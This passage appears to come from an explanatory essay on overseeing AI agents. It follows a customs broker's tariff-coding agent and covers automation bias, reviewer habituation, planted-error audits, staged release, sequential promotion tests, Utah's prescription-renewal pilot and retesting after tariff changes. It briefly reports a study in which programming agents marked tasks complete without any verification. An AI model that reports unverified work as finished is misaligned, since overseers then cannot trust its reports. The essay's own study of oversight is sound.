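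Psychologists have long known that people supervise reliable machines badly. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is the classic account. As *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarizes it, designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and do the rest. Because the system usually works, its operators get little practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are poorly prepared when it fails. A clerk who no longer codes ordinary T-shirts may likewise become slower to notice an unusual one.

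The same article describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while people without the aid missed 3%. Researchers call this tendency to rely too much on machines "automation bias."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment with a language-model agent. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with it in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about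 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point. People may add little as a second check if they miss the same things as the first.

Anthropic used this study to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, which it sells as part of the product. Testers with nothing of their own at stake may be less careful than programmers at work. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But these objections don't explain the large drop in the testers' refusals as the requests accumulated.

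Anthropic's data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a longer piece of work. Some difference is natural because plans are more a matter of taste than commands, but the gap suggests that people take a review more seriously when reviews are rare and there is something to decide. A clerk would probably do better with one question about the fiber content than with six requests to approve individual steps of the T-shirt entry.

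Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience too, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

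That is plausible, but the interruptions don't prove that people were supervising well. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by complaints that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Watching an agent also works better for software, where a programmer can often undo a change, than for customs entries, which the agent may file before anyone can interrupt it.

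Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same drift among people who review code written by AI agents. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews in public software projects. From the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

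Yu and colleagues favor habit as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But an improvement in the agents' code would also explain this pattern, since good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

If people approve the agent's answers carelessly, a trust perimeter can lose the benefit of escalation. In the earlier example with 10,000 shipments, the agent sent 670 to people, and 66 errors were expected in total. The agent would have handled about 92% of those 670 correctly, so a clerk who sees its proposed answers will find that approving them nearly always works. If the clerks approve everything, the total returns to 109 errors, the same as with no detector.

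### Testing the reviewers

An office can measure its clerks' attention by planting entries with known errors in the review queue and counting how many the clerks catch. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 entries a day and one in 50 contains a planted error. After 25 working days, the clerk has seen 50 planted errors. If the clerk caught 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The software must remove the planted entries before filing, just as Anthropic made sure none of its dangerous commands could run.

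The planted errors should resemble real ones. A clerk who notices an invented code may still miss a real code for the wrong product, and agents that can search make the second mistake more often. The office should also count how many correct entries each clerk rejects, because otherwise a clerk who rejected everything would get the best score.

Approval times are easier to collect, and the office could use them to spot the clerk in the earlier example who approves every entry within two seconds. But it has to measure how long the clerk has the file open, not how long the request waits. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined, probably because requests spent longer in the queue. Even the time on screen is only a warning sign, because a clerk can leave a file open without reading it.

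If the edit rate, or how often clerks change the agent's draft, falls from 8% to 2%, the agent may have improved or the clerks may have stopped looking. Planting errors in some drafts helps show which. If the clerks still catch 80% of the planted errors, the agent has probably improved, but if they now catch only 40%, somebody should recheck the recent approvals.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. Rotation seems sensible, though they didn't test it. A long run may not indicate careless reviewing, because if 97% of requests deserve approval, even a perfect reviewer has a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row.

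Blind review prevents the agent's answer from influencing the clerk. The clerk sees the documents for the blended T-shirts but not the agent's proposed code, chooses a code, and then compares it with the agent's. This conflicts somewhat with AWS's advice to include the agent's reasoning so that the reviewer can decide quickly. A reasonable compromise is to start by showing the evidence and the agent's reason for stopping, and reveal the proposed code only after the clerk has chosen.

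Classifying every entry from scratch would use up most of the time the agent saves. The office could reserve blind review for expensive entries and a random sample of the rest. If the sample includes some ordinary T-shirts, it also gives clerks some of the practice that Bainbridge worried they would lose. Blind review doesn't help when the documents are wrong, because the clerk and the agent will both rely on the same false invoice.

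### Who sees the customer's information?

Handing over a case also shows it to someone who might otherwise never have seen it. In 2026, Meta tested human callers for Muse, its personal AI agent, which can phone businesses to book appointments or get quotes. Muse could pass a request to a trained contractor, who made the call instead. According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, which relays a Reuters report on internal company posts, Meta turned on the feature for half of its employees. One reason for using human callers was that some businesses refuse to talk to a machine. An employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse.

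The human callers succeeded in 95% to 98% of tests, according to a Meta vice-president, and calls by the AI alone succeeded less often. But employees worried that the contractors would receive sensitive information by accident. One wrote that the company was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary details to them. Another reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. A Meta spokesman said that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that the test was meant to add privacy and safety protections before a public release.

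Handovers can be much more common than users expect. Google told The New York Times in 2019 that about a quarter of calls by Duplex, its phone-booking system, began with a human caller. Of the calls that began with the machine, 15% needed a person to step in. People therefore took part in about 36% of calls.

The broker has the same problem with an outside contractor who helps with escalated entries. The contractor needs the product number and the supplier's address to ask a supplier about fiber weights, but doesn't need the purchase price or details of the importer's other shipments, which are confidential. A clerk checking the declared value does need the price. The agent should choose the evidence to fit the question and the recipient instead of attaching the whole file each time. Clients should also know that people outside the office may see their documents.

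### What the EU AI Act requires

Safin and Balta point out that the law sometimes settles whether a person must be involved. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias by name, and overseers should be able to remain aware of it.

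The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether oversight counts as "effective" in an office like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

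These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The list covers some systems for migration and border control, but those deal with people rather than goods, so an agent that files T-shirt entries is probably not high-risk under the Act.

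## How is the agent given more kinds of cases?

The broker's agent now files cotton T-shirt entries on its own and sends everything else to clerks. About 200 of the escalated entries each week are for knitted cotton socks, which fall under another tariff heading, 61.15. Socks are a good candidate for the next case class because they are common, their code depends on similar facts to a T-shirt's, and clerks already produce the answers needed to test the agent.

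### From shadow mode to an audit sample

The broker first runs the agent in shadow mode. The agent prepares a complete entry for every sock shipment, but the software doesn't file it. A clerk who can't see the agent's entry prepares and files the real one. After three weeks, the broker has 600 pairs of entries to compare, including those for shipments with badly scanned or incomplete documents, which a collection of old files might leave out.

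Suppose the agent and the clerks disagree on 13 of the 600 entries. If the broker assumes the clerks are always right, the agent's error rate appears to be 2.2%, and it fails a 1% limit. But an expert examines the 13 and finds that the clerk was wrong in 12, which is normal for people who get 2% of entries wrong. The agent made only one mistake in 600 entries, so it would pass.

As in any test against clerks' codes, the expert also has to recheck some of the 587 entries on which the agent and the clerks agreed. If she rechecks 100 and finds nothing wrong, as many as 3% of the 587 could still be wrong, so she needs to recheck several hundred. The agent must work from the documents as they arrived. If it runs in the evening, after a clerk has added the supplier's answer about fiber content to the file, its score will be too high.

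Shadow mode can't show what happens after the agent acts, because the software doesn't file the agent's entries with customs or send its questions to suppliers. So the broker next lets the agent submit its entries to a clerk, who approves each one before the software files it. This tests the connection to the customs system and the agent's handling of replies.

Approval gives weaker evidence about the codes than shadow mode does, because the clerk now sees the agent's answer first. The clerks' corrections include only the mistakes they notice:

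**error rate ≈ correction rate / share of errors that clerks catch**

If clerks correct 1% of the agent's entries, and planted errors show that they catch 80% of mistakes, the agent gets about 1.25% wrong. If they catch only 40%, it gets 2.5% wrong.

Finally, the agent files sock entries alone and clerks check an audit sample afterwards. The broker can begin with 20 entries a week while clerks handle the other 180, which engineers call a staged release. If a problem that the earlier steps missed appears when the agent acts alone, it affects 20 entries a week instead of 200. The 20 have to be chosen at random because a clerk would probably pick easy ones.

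| Step | What the broker learns | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How often the agent's entries are right on current shipments | How customs and suppliers respond to its actions |
| Approval of every entry | Whether filing works, and how often clerks change a draft | How many mistakes the clerks overlook |
| Acting alone, with an audit sample | The error rate without a person's help, and the consequences of mistakes | Which of the unchecked entries are wrong |

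The audit sample also provides evidence slowly. If clerks check 10% of 200 entries a week, they need 15 weeks to check 299. The broker should therefore prove the class in shadow mode and use the audit to confirm the result.

### When is the agent ready for the next step?

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose an explicit rule for promoting an agent. Each of its skills has its own level. The agent starts by only observing, then produces drafts that stay in a sandbox, then drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone. A person can authorize the move from observing to drafting without any test. Each later promotion depends on the agent's correction rate in successive windows, or groups of consecutive outputs:

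**promote if all of these hold:**

- **the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier**
- **the correction rate is at or below a set limit**
- **enough outputs pass a quality score, if a validated one exists**
- **a person has authorized the promotion**

The authorization is valuable because it leaves a record of who accepted the risk. Weber and Taneja also recognize that a low correction rate may come from inattentive reviewers, so they recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. But the formula doesn't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of those errors. A broker could add that requirement, or replace the correction rate with the estimated error rate calculated above.

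Read literally, the rule's demand for improvement can also hold back an agent that clerks never correct. Suppose each window contains 200 sock entries and clerks correct none of them in four successive windows. The latest rate isn't lower than the rate three windows earlier, so the rule doesn't promote the agent. If the clerks had made one correction in the earliest window and none since, the rule could promote it.

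This also affects agents with imperfect records. An agent with a constant 0.5% correction rate has about a 35% chance of doing better than it did three windows earlier, purely by luck. At a constant 0.1%, the chance is about 15%. So among steady agents already below the limit, the rule delays the best ones longest. Presumably Weber and Taneja wanted evidence that an agent had learned something, but a broker only needs to know that it is good enough and isn't getting worse. Requiring that the correction rate has not clearly risen would be enough.

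The limit has the opposite weakness because it applies to the observed rate, and Weber and Taneja don't specify how many outputs a window should contain. With no corrections in 50 outputs, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The broker should compare the upper bound on the true rate with the limit, using the sample sizes from the earlier section on proving a class.

Weber and Taneja, who work for Pheo, ran a pilot of the software that would apply their framework. They used 40 to 60 prompts for each setup, and one language model scored another's answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the software turned a professional's material into explicit guidance on method and style. When the topics changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot measured the quality of answers, but Weber and Taneja didn't promote an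 agent and then measure its performance, so they didn't test the rule.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes another scheme, in which every agent starts with read-only permission, whatever its test results. The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, and safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency make up the rest. To reach the highest tier, an agent has to keep its score at 96 or more for the whole window.

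An agent could do this with an accuracy score of 84 if it scored 100 on everything else, because 0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96. If the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks done correctly, the agent would be getting about one task in six wrong. Safety has a separate minimum that high scores elsewhere can't offset, and a customs broker would want the same for accuracy. The scheme also promotes the whole agent, so a good record on T-shirts would raise its permissions for drones too, unless the broker used a separate agent for each. AWS presents the scheme as a design and reports no results from using it.

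### Can the broker extend the perimeter to similar cases without testing them?

Testing each class takes hundreds of cases, so a broker may want to use the agent's success on T-shirts as evidence about socks. SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues published in 2015, makes this kind of reasoning precise. They designed it for problems where even a trial can do harm, such as choosing settings for electrical stimulation of a patient's spinal cord. The algorithm tries a setting only if it can show from earlier results that the setting is safe.

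To do this, it assumes that performance changes gradually, so that two similar settings can't give very different results. Someone has to state a maximum loss per unit of distance. The algorithm may then try a new point if

**proven lower bound − maximum loss per unit × distance ≥ floor**

Suppose the proven lower bound is 99%, performance can fall by at most 2 points per unit, and the floor is 97%. The algorithm may then extend by one unit, because 99 − 2 × 1 = 97. It then collects results at the new point. If these prove a lower bound of 98%, it can go another half unit. If they prove only 97%, it can't go any further in that direction. The safe region therefore grows in small steps from the proven points, and the algorithm can't reach a good region on the far side of a bad one.

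Some features of customs entries may fit the assumption. An agent that handles invoices of 10 lines well will probably do nearly as well on 11, and small differences in the clarity of a scan may matter just as little. But the wording of the tariff creates abrupt changes, so two invoices that differ by the word "compression" can need different codes. Ordinary cotton socks have the code 6115.95, while graduated compression socks, which people wear for varicose veins, belong under 6115.10.

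A change in the right answer doesn't necessarily make the agent less accurate. An agent that has learned the rule and reads the word can be 99% accurate on both kinds of sock, but if it has only learned to give this supplier's socks 6115.95, its accuracy can fall from 99% to zero when the description differs by that one word. SafeOpt needs a limit, set in advance, on how steeply accuracy can fall, and the broker can't work that out from ordinary socks. If accuracy actually falls by 10 points per unit instead of 2, the "safe" extension reaches cases with 89% accuracy.

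Brokers also need such an assumption less than doctors do. A doctor can learn how a patient responds to a setting only by using it, but a broker can test the agent on compression socks in shadow mode, without filing anything. Similarity is still useful for deciding what to test next, but it is a weak reason to let the agent handle a new kind of case. The exception is perhaps when cases differ by a measurable feature, such as the number of invoice lines, because the broker can check how fast accuracy falls as that number rises.

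### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

The American company Doctronic has been testing a staged release in medicine since around the start of 2026. A patient in Utah who needs to renew a prescription answers questions from Doctronic's AI, which then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. The AI can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

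The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, sets out three stages of physician review. Physicians would review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI could send renewals directly, and physicians would review every decision afterwards. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

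Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed agreement required only 250 patients in total. It covered 192 medicines, so the first phase would have averaged between one and two patients per medicine. Utah has since changed this. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve each advance.

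The change is a clear improvement, but the groups may still be too broad. The original list put flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, in the same cardiovascular class as common blood pressure medicines. Hundreds of correct renewals of blood pressure medicines would be little evidence that the agent can renew flecainide correctly. Utah has now removed flecainide from the pilot, along with the headache medicine butalbital.

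Results from the first five months appeared in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second physician usually thought the first had been too cautious in asking for more information. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommendations.

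The 97% figure overstates agreement. A second physician reviewed cases that the first had declined to approve, but the published results don't mention a second review of the 91% that the first had approved, so the extra review could only raise the figure. But physicians disagree with one another too, so the 9% of recommendations that the first physician didn't approve weren't necessarily dangerous. State of Utah slides report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree among themselves.

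In the other 28% of cases, the AI didn't recommend renewal. Physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious, which is nearly 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce false escalations, but the physicians' earlier reviews covered the AI before tuning, so Doctronic would need new reviews before the tuned version acted alone.

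The data are also limited because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, on a small sample, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements itself and rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to mislead the AI found potential vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

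In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The two later set up a joint working group. The department's answer is reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't address the phase without a physician, which the board may fear more.

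That phase has taken longer to begin than the original count of 250 patients suggested. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported in October 2026 that physicians still had to approve every recommended renewal. The pilot therefore provides evidence of how often physicians agree with the AI, but not of how well the AI performs alone.

The signed agreement lists the figures that Doctronic must report, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but doesn't set a pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does set pass marks for Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions. It requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%,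 and at most nine in the next 1,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

Numerical thresholds make it harder to give an AI more kinds of cases just because people are impatient. But in the Doctronic data, two physicians appear to agree with each other only about 91% of the time, so an AI is unlikely to agree with them 98% of the time unless the cases are clearer or the reviewers are lenient. A broker that wants a strict threshold should first measure how often two experts choose the same code for the same socks.

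Utah is also expanding what AI may do. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that the state announced in October 2026. One allows an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe certain acne medicines. Choosing a first treatment is a different task from renewing one that a physician chose, so the renewal results are poor evidence that an AI can do it well. Utah again starts with review by professionals and relaxes it in later phases.

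### Waymo's motorways

Waymo has extended its driverless taxis to new cities and new kinds of road in a similar order. Its cars usually drive first with a safety specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees without one, and later carry the public. Employees began riding on motorways around Phoenix without a specialist in January 2024. Waymo opened motorway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025.

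Motorways are harder to add than they look. They have no pedestrians or traffic lights on an ordinary day, but a self-driving car at motorway speed has less room for mistakes and can't safely stop in its lane when it is unsure. Dangerous situations are also rare per mile, so even a long record of success may include few of them, just as a customs test can easily miss rare, expensive errors.

Giving the agent more cases of the same kind is also an expansion. Waymo's remote confirmations worked during small power cuts but failed when hundreds of its cars sent requests for them in San Francisco. The broker should therefore raise the agent's daily limit in stages, even if all the additional shipments are socks.

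### Planning the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies may sell them, and a significant change usually requires another review. This is awkward for developers who want to improve their AI software regularly. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company may make the changes described in it without another review.

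FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a company's plan for changing an AI device have three parts. The plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the company will develop and test each one, including the results it must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks. The company can't use the plan to make a change that fails its test or to give the device a different intended use. Changes that the plan doesn't describe may need a new submission.

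A broker could write a similar plan before it tests the agent on socks:

| Part of the plan | Content for cotton socks |
|---|---|
| Change | Let the agent file entries for ordinary cotton socks from established suppliers |
| Excluded | Compression socks, baby socks, blended fibers |
| Test | The next 473 shipments in shadow mode; an expert codes each one without seeing the agent's answer |
| Pass mark | No more than one wrong entry |
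| Release | 20 entries a week for a month, then up to 200 |
| Approval | A named manager signs before each increase |
| If the test fails | Clerks keep the socks; any new attempt needs a new plan |

The plan makes it harder to lower the pass mark after a disappointing result. It also lets a client or auditor judge the expansion before it happens. The plan can still be too permissive. In the FDA's version, an outside agency can object, while a broker that writes and approves its own plan might ask its insurer or a large client to review it.

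### Checking until the agent passes

The last row of that plan matters because the usual sample sizes apply to a single test. Suppose the broker has no plan. It simply watches the sock entries and promotes the agent as soon as it gets 299 in a row right. An agent with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of getting the first 299 right. But if the broker keeps waiting, such a run will eventually come. The average wait for n successes in a row is

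**(1 − sⁿ) / ((1 − s) × sⁿ)**

where s is the chance of success on each entry. For a 99% success rate and a run of 299, this is about 1,920 entries, or less than ten weeks at 200 entries a week. The broker would then promote an agent that is exactly at the limit and believe that it had only a 5% chance of doing so.

A shorter run is a much worse test. An agent that gets 5% of its actions wrong needs on average only about 240 actions to produce 50 correct ones in a row. A scheme that continuously checks only the latest 50 actions could therefore promote such an agent quite soon, despite its earlier failures.

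The broker can avoid this by using a test that allows for constant checking. Abraham Wald developed the basic method during the Second World War to inspect military supplies with fewer samples. In a version for socks, the broker starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every entry:

- **correct entry: multiply the score by 0.998 / 0.99**
- **wrong entry: multiply the score by 0.002 / 0.01, which is 0.2**

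The score compares how well an error rate of 0.2% explains the results with how well 1% explains them. The broker promotes the agent if the score reaches 20. If the entries are independent and the true error rate is 1% or more, the chance that the agent is ever promoted is at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how often the broker checks the score.

A flawless agent reaches a score of 20 after 373 entries, and each mistake adds about 200 entries. An agent with a 0.2% error rate needs about 620 entries on average, or roughly three weeks. This is slower than requiring 299 flawless entries, but the broker can check the score every day and doesn't have to start again after a mistake. If somebody changes the agent, though, the score has to go back to 1.

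### Keeping correct answers after the reviews stop

While clerks code every shipment, the broker can compare each of the agent's codes with a clerk's. Once the agent files alone, clerks code only the unusual shipments, so the broker has no clerk's code to compare for most shipments.

Suppose the agent handles 900 of 1,000 sock entries alone and escalates 100. Clerks find that its proposed code was wrong for 10 of the 100. A 10% error rate would overstate the agent's overall error rate, because it escalated the entries it was least sure about. Dividing the 10 errors by all 1,000 entries gives 1%, but this assumes the agent made no mistakes in the other 900, which nobody has checked. If the broker then retrains the agent on all 1,000 codes, the agent will also learn any mistakes it made in the 900.

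Waiting for complaints doesn't solve this, because customs may question a wrong code months later or never. The agent's own report that it has finished a job doesn't show that its answer is correct either. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with programming agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, and 57.8% of those items had no test or other verification between the edit and the mark. Some of that work was probably fine, but the mark alone couldn't show it.

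The remedy is to keep checking a random share of the entries that the agent files alone. The share need not be the same everywhere, as long as the broker knows the chance of selection and weights the results accordingly:

**estimated errors = sum of (errors found / share checked) over all groups**

For example, the agent files 1,800 sock entries from long-standing suppliers and 200 from recently qualified ones. Clerks check 5% of the first group and half of the second.

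| Suppliers | Entries | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 1,800 | 90 | 1 | 20 |
| Recent | 200 | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 2,000 | 190 | 5 | 28 |

The estimated error rate is 28 in 2,000, or 1.4%. Dividing 5 errors by 190 checks gives a higher figure, 2.6%, because the sample contains a far larger share of recent suppliers than the real traffic does. The 1.4% is uncertain, since one error among the 90 checks accounts for most of it.

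Clerks should code the audited entries without seeing the agent's answer, as they did in shadow mode. They can also examine entries that look suspicious, but the broker should leave those out of the estimate because they weren't chosen at random. Utah's agreement with Doctronic plans a monthly check of 5% to 10% of renewals and a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases, which keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement calls for a review of every decision in that phase. Reviewing 100 decisions instead of 1,000 would give the state a much less precise estimate just as the AI starts acting alone.

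## When should the agent lose a permission it had?

The broker's agent now files entries for cotton T-shirts and socks on its own, based on its results in earlier tests. Those tests show how one version of the agent handled certain shipments under the rules at the time. If the shipments, the rules or the agent change, the results may no longer show how well it works.

| What changed | Example | Do the documents look unusual? | Response |
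|---|---|---|---|
| The cases | A new supplier with a different invoice layout | Usually | Send these shipments to clerks and test the agent on them |
| The right answer | A new tariff on the same shirts | No | Stop filing affected entries, correct the stored answers and test again |
| The agent | A new model version, prompt or tool | No | Test the new version before it files anything |

Statisticians call a change in the cases covariate shift and a change in the right answer concept drift. A novelty detector can help only with covariate shift. After a new tariff, for example, a T-shirt invoice looks the same as last week's, but the correct duty is different. Replacing the model can also disable the detector. If the detector measures distances in the model's internal numbers, its stored scores came from the old model, and its threshold isn't valid until someone recomputes those scores with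 the new one.

Weber and Taneja also match the response to the cause. If the professional whose work the agent imitates has changed methods, the agent needs new examples. If the agent has got worse, the operator should return to an earlier version and review more of its work. If the standard for judging the work has changed, the operator should rescore past results. The wrong response may not help. For example, if the agent makes errors because of a new tariff, going back to last month's version won't fix them, because that version would charge the old duty too.

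### Two changes in US trade policy

On 29 August 2025, the order *Suspending Duty-Free De Minimis Treatment for All Countries* (Federal Register, 2025) ended duty-free treatment for goods worth $800 or less. Parcels sent by courier then needed an entry in US Customs and Border Protection's filing system and were subject to all the usual duties. For postal parcels, the carrier could pay a percentage of the value or, for the first six months, a flat $80, $160 or $200. The percentage and the flat amount both depended on the country's tariff under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that President Trump had used to impose tariffs.

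On 28 August, no duty was due on a $100 parcel arriving by post from a country with a 15% emergency tariff. A day later, the duty on an identical parcel was $15 or $80, depending on how the carrier calculated it.

The order changed which cases came in as well as the correct answers, as the surge at UPS showed. A broker that corrected its stored answers would still have had too few tests on small parcels from private senders.

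On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the emergency law doesn't authorize tariffs. According to CBP's *Ending Collection of International Emergency Economic Powers Act Duties* (2026), the agency stopped collecting the tariffs imposed under that law on 24 February and deactivated the tariff numbers that brokers had used to declare them.

The ruling didn't make the old answers correct again. Mondaq's *Return Of The Tariffs* describes a 10% surcharge on most imports that took effect under a different law as the emergency tariffs ended. The White House's *Continuing the Suspension of Duty-Free De Minimis Treatment for All Countries* (2026) kept the exemption for small parcels suspended, so $10 was now due on the $100 postal parcel.

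| Stored answer in a past test case | Change of 29 August 2025 | Change of 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HS code, such as 6109.10 | Still right | Still right |
| "No duty" on a parcel worth $800 or less | Wrong (for China and Hong Kong, already wrong) | Still wrong |
| Duty on a larger shipment, including an emergency tariff | Unaffected | Wrong |
| Tariff number for the emergency tariff | Unaffected | Wrong, because the number is inactive |
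| Duties under other trade laws, such as those on steel | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Some of the wrong answers are hard to spot. An importer of $10,000 worth of shirts from a country with a 10% emergency tariff owed an extra $1,000 both before and after 24 February, but under different tariff numbers. A test that compared only the amounts would have missed the difference. Goods that were already on a ship before 24 February and entered the country before 28 February were exempt from the surcharge. Two identical shipments that entered on 26 February could therefore be charged different amounts, depending on when they were loaded, and the broker's old test cases may not include the loading date.

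A tariff change can also make a previously harmless mistake affect the duty an agent calculates. The 10% surcharge applied to shirts from both Bangladesh and Vietnam until it expired on 24 July 2026. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) lists the extra tariffs that replaced it, which are 10% for Bangladesh and 12.5% for Vietnam. An agent that mistakes Vietnam for Bangladesh would have calculated the right duty in June, but in August it would underpay by $250 on $10,000 worth of shirts. Mondaq's *Global Tariffs, Repackaged* (2026) also warns importers not to assume that the earlier exemptions carried over.

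CBP issued instructions for the surcharge on 23 February, the day before it took effect, so brokers had little time to prepare. CBP's *Harmonized System Update (HSU) 2605* (2026), issued the same day, contained 169 tariff records. No shipment had yet entered under the new rules, so nobody could test an agent on real cases.

The broker can still reuse much of its evidence if it stores the code, origin, value and duty of each test case separately. It can keep the answers that remain right, recalculate the duty and rerun the agent on the old documents. Having an ordinary program calculate the duty from a table of rates would be even simpler. A specialist could then check the table after each change, and the agent's record on codes would still count as evidence.

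Every stored answer also needs a date, because a court can later change which answer is correct. *New U.S. Tariffs Replace Expiring Section 122 Tariffs* (Glick, 2026) reports that the Court of International Trade ruled against the 10% surcharge in May 2026. The government appealed, and importers may eventually get refunds. CBP is already refunding the emergency tariffs in phases, and Thompson Hine's *CBP Confirms June 29, 2026 IEEPA Tariff Refund Process Phase 2 Launch* (2026) covers the second phase. If auditors judged entries from 2025 by today's rates, they would count correct entries as errors.

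### Expiry dates and lists of changes

Hsu and colleagues propose giving each deployed agent an Agent Reliability Profile, a document with an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner. The list normally includes a new domain, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate work to one another, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behavior. They want operators to distinguish changes that void the Profile from those that require a partial retest and those that don't matter.

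Everything on that list happens inside the operator's system. A customs broker should add changes outside it, in particular any new duty, exemption or tariff number that applies to a class the agent may file. CBP announces these publicly, so a program could compare each announcement with the agent's permitted codes and suspend the affected classes before the change takes effect.

The expiry date covers changes that nobody thought to list. The sample boundary for T-shirts allowed one month, which would have been far too long for duties in 2025. That April, the "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day. At the pace Flexport reported for 2025, one month would have included about three changes in tariff policy.

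A full retest every month would also take a lot of work. An office with 200 T-shirt shipments a week would have to use about a third of them to collect 299 cases each month. If nothing on the list has changed and the audit sample still looks good, a named person could confirm both and extend the permission without a full retest. Hsu and colleagues mention the option of automatically revoking a Profile at set intervals unless somebody reaffirms or revalidates it. This guards against neglect, because the T-shirts go to clerks if nobody acts. The broker should stagger the renewal dates, though, because forgetting a shared date could send fifty classes to the clerks on the same morning.

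### What to retest after a model upgrade

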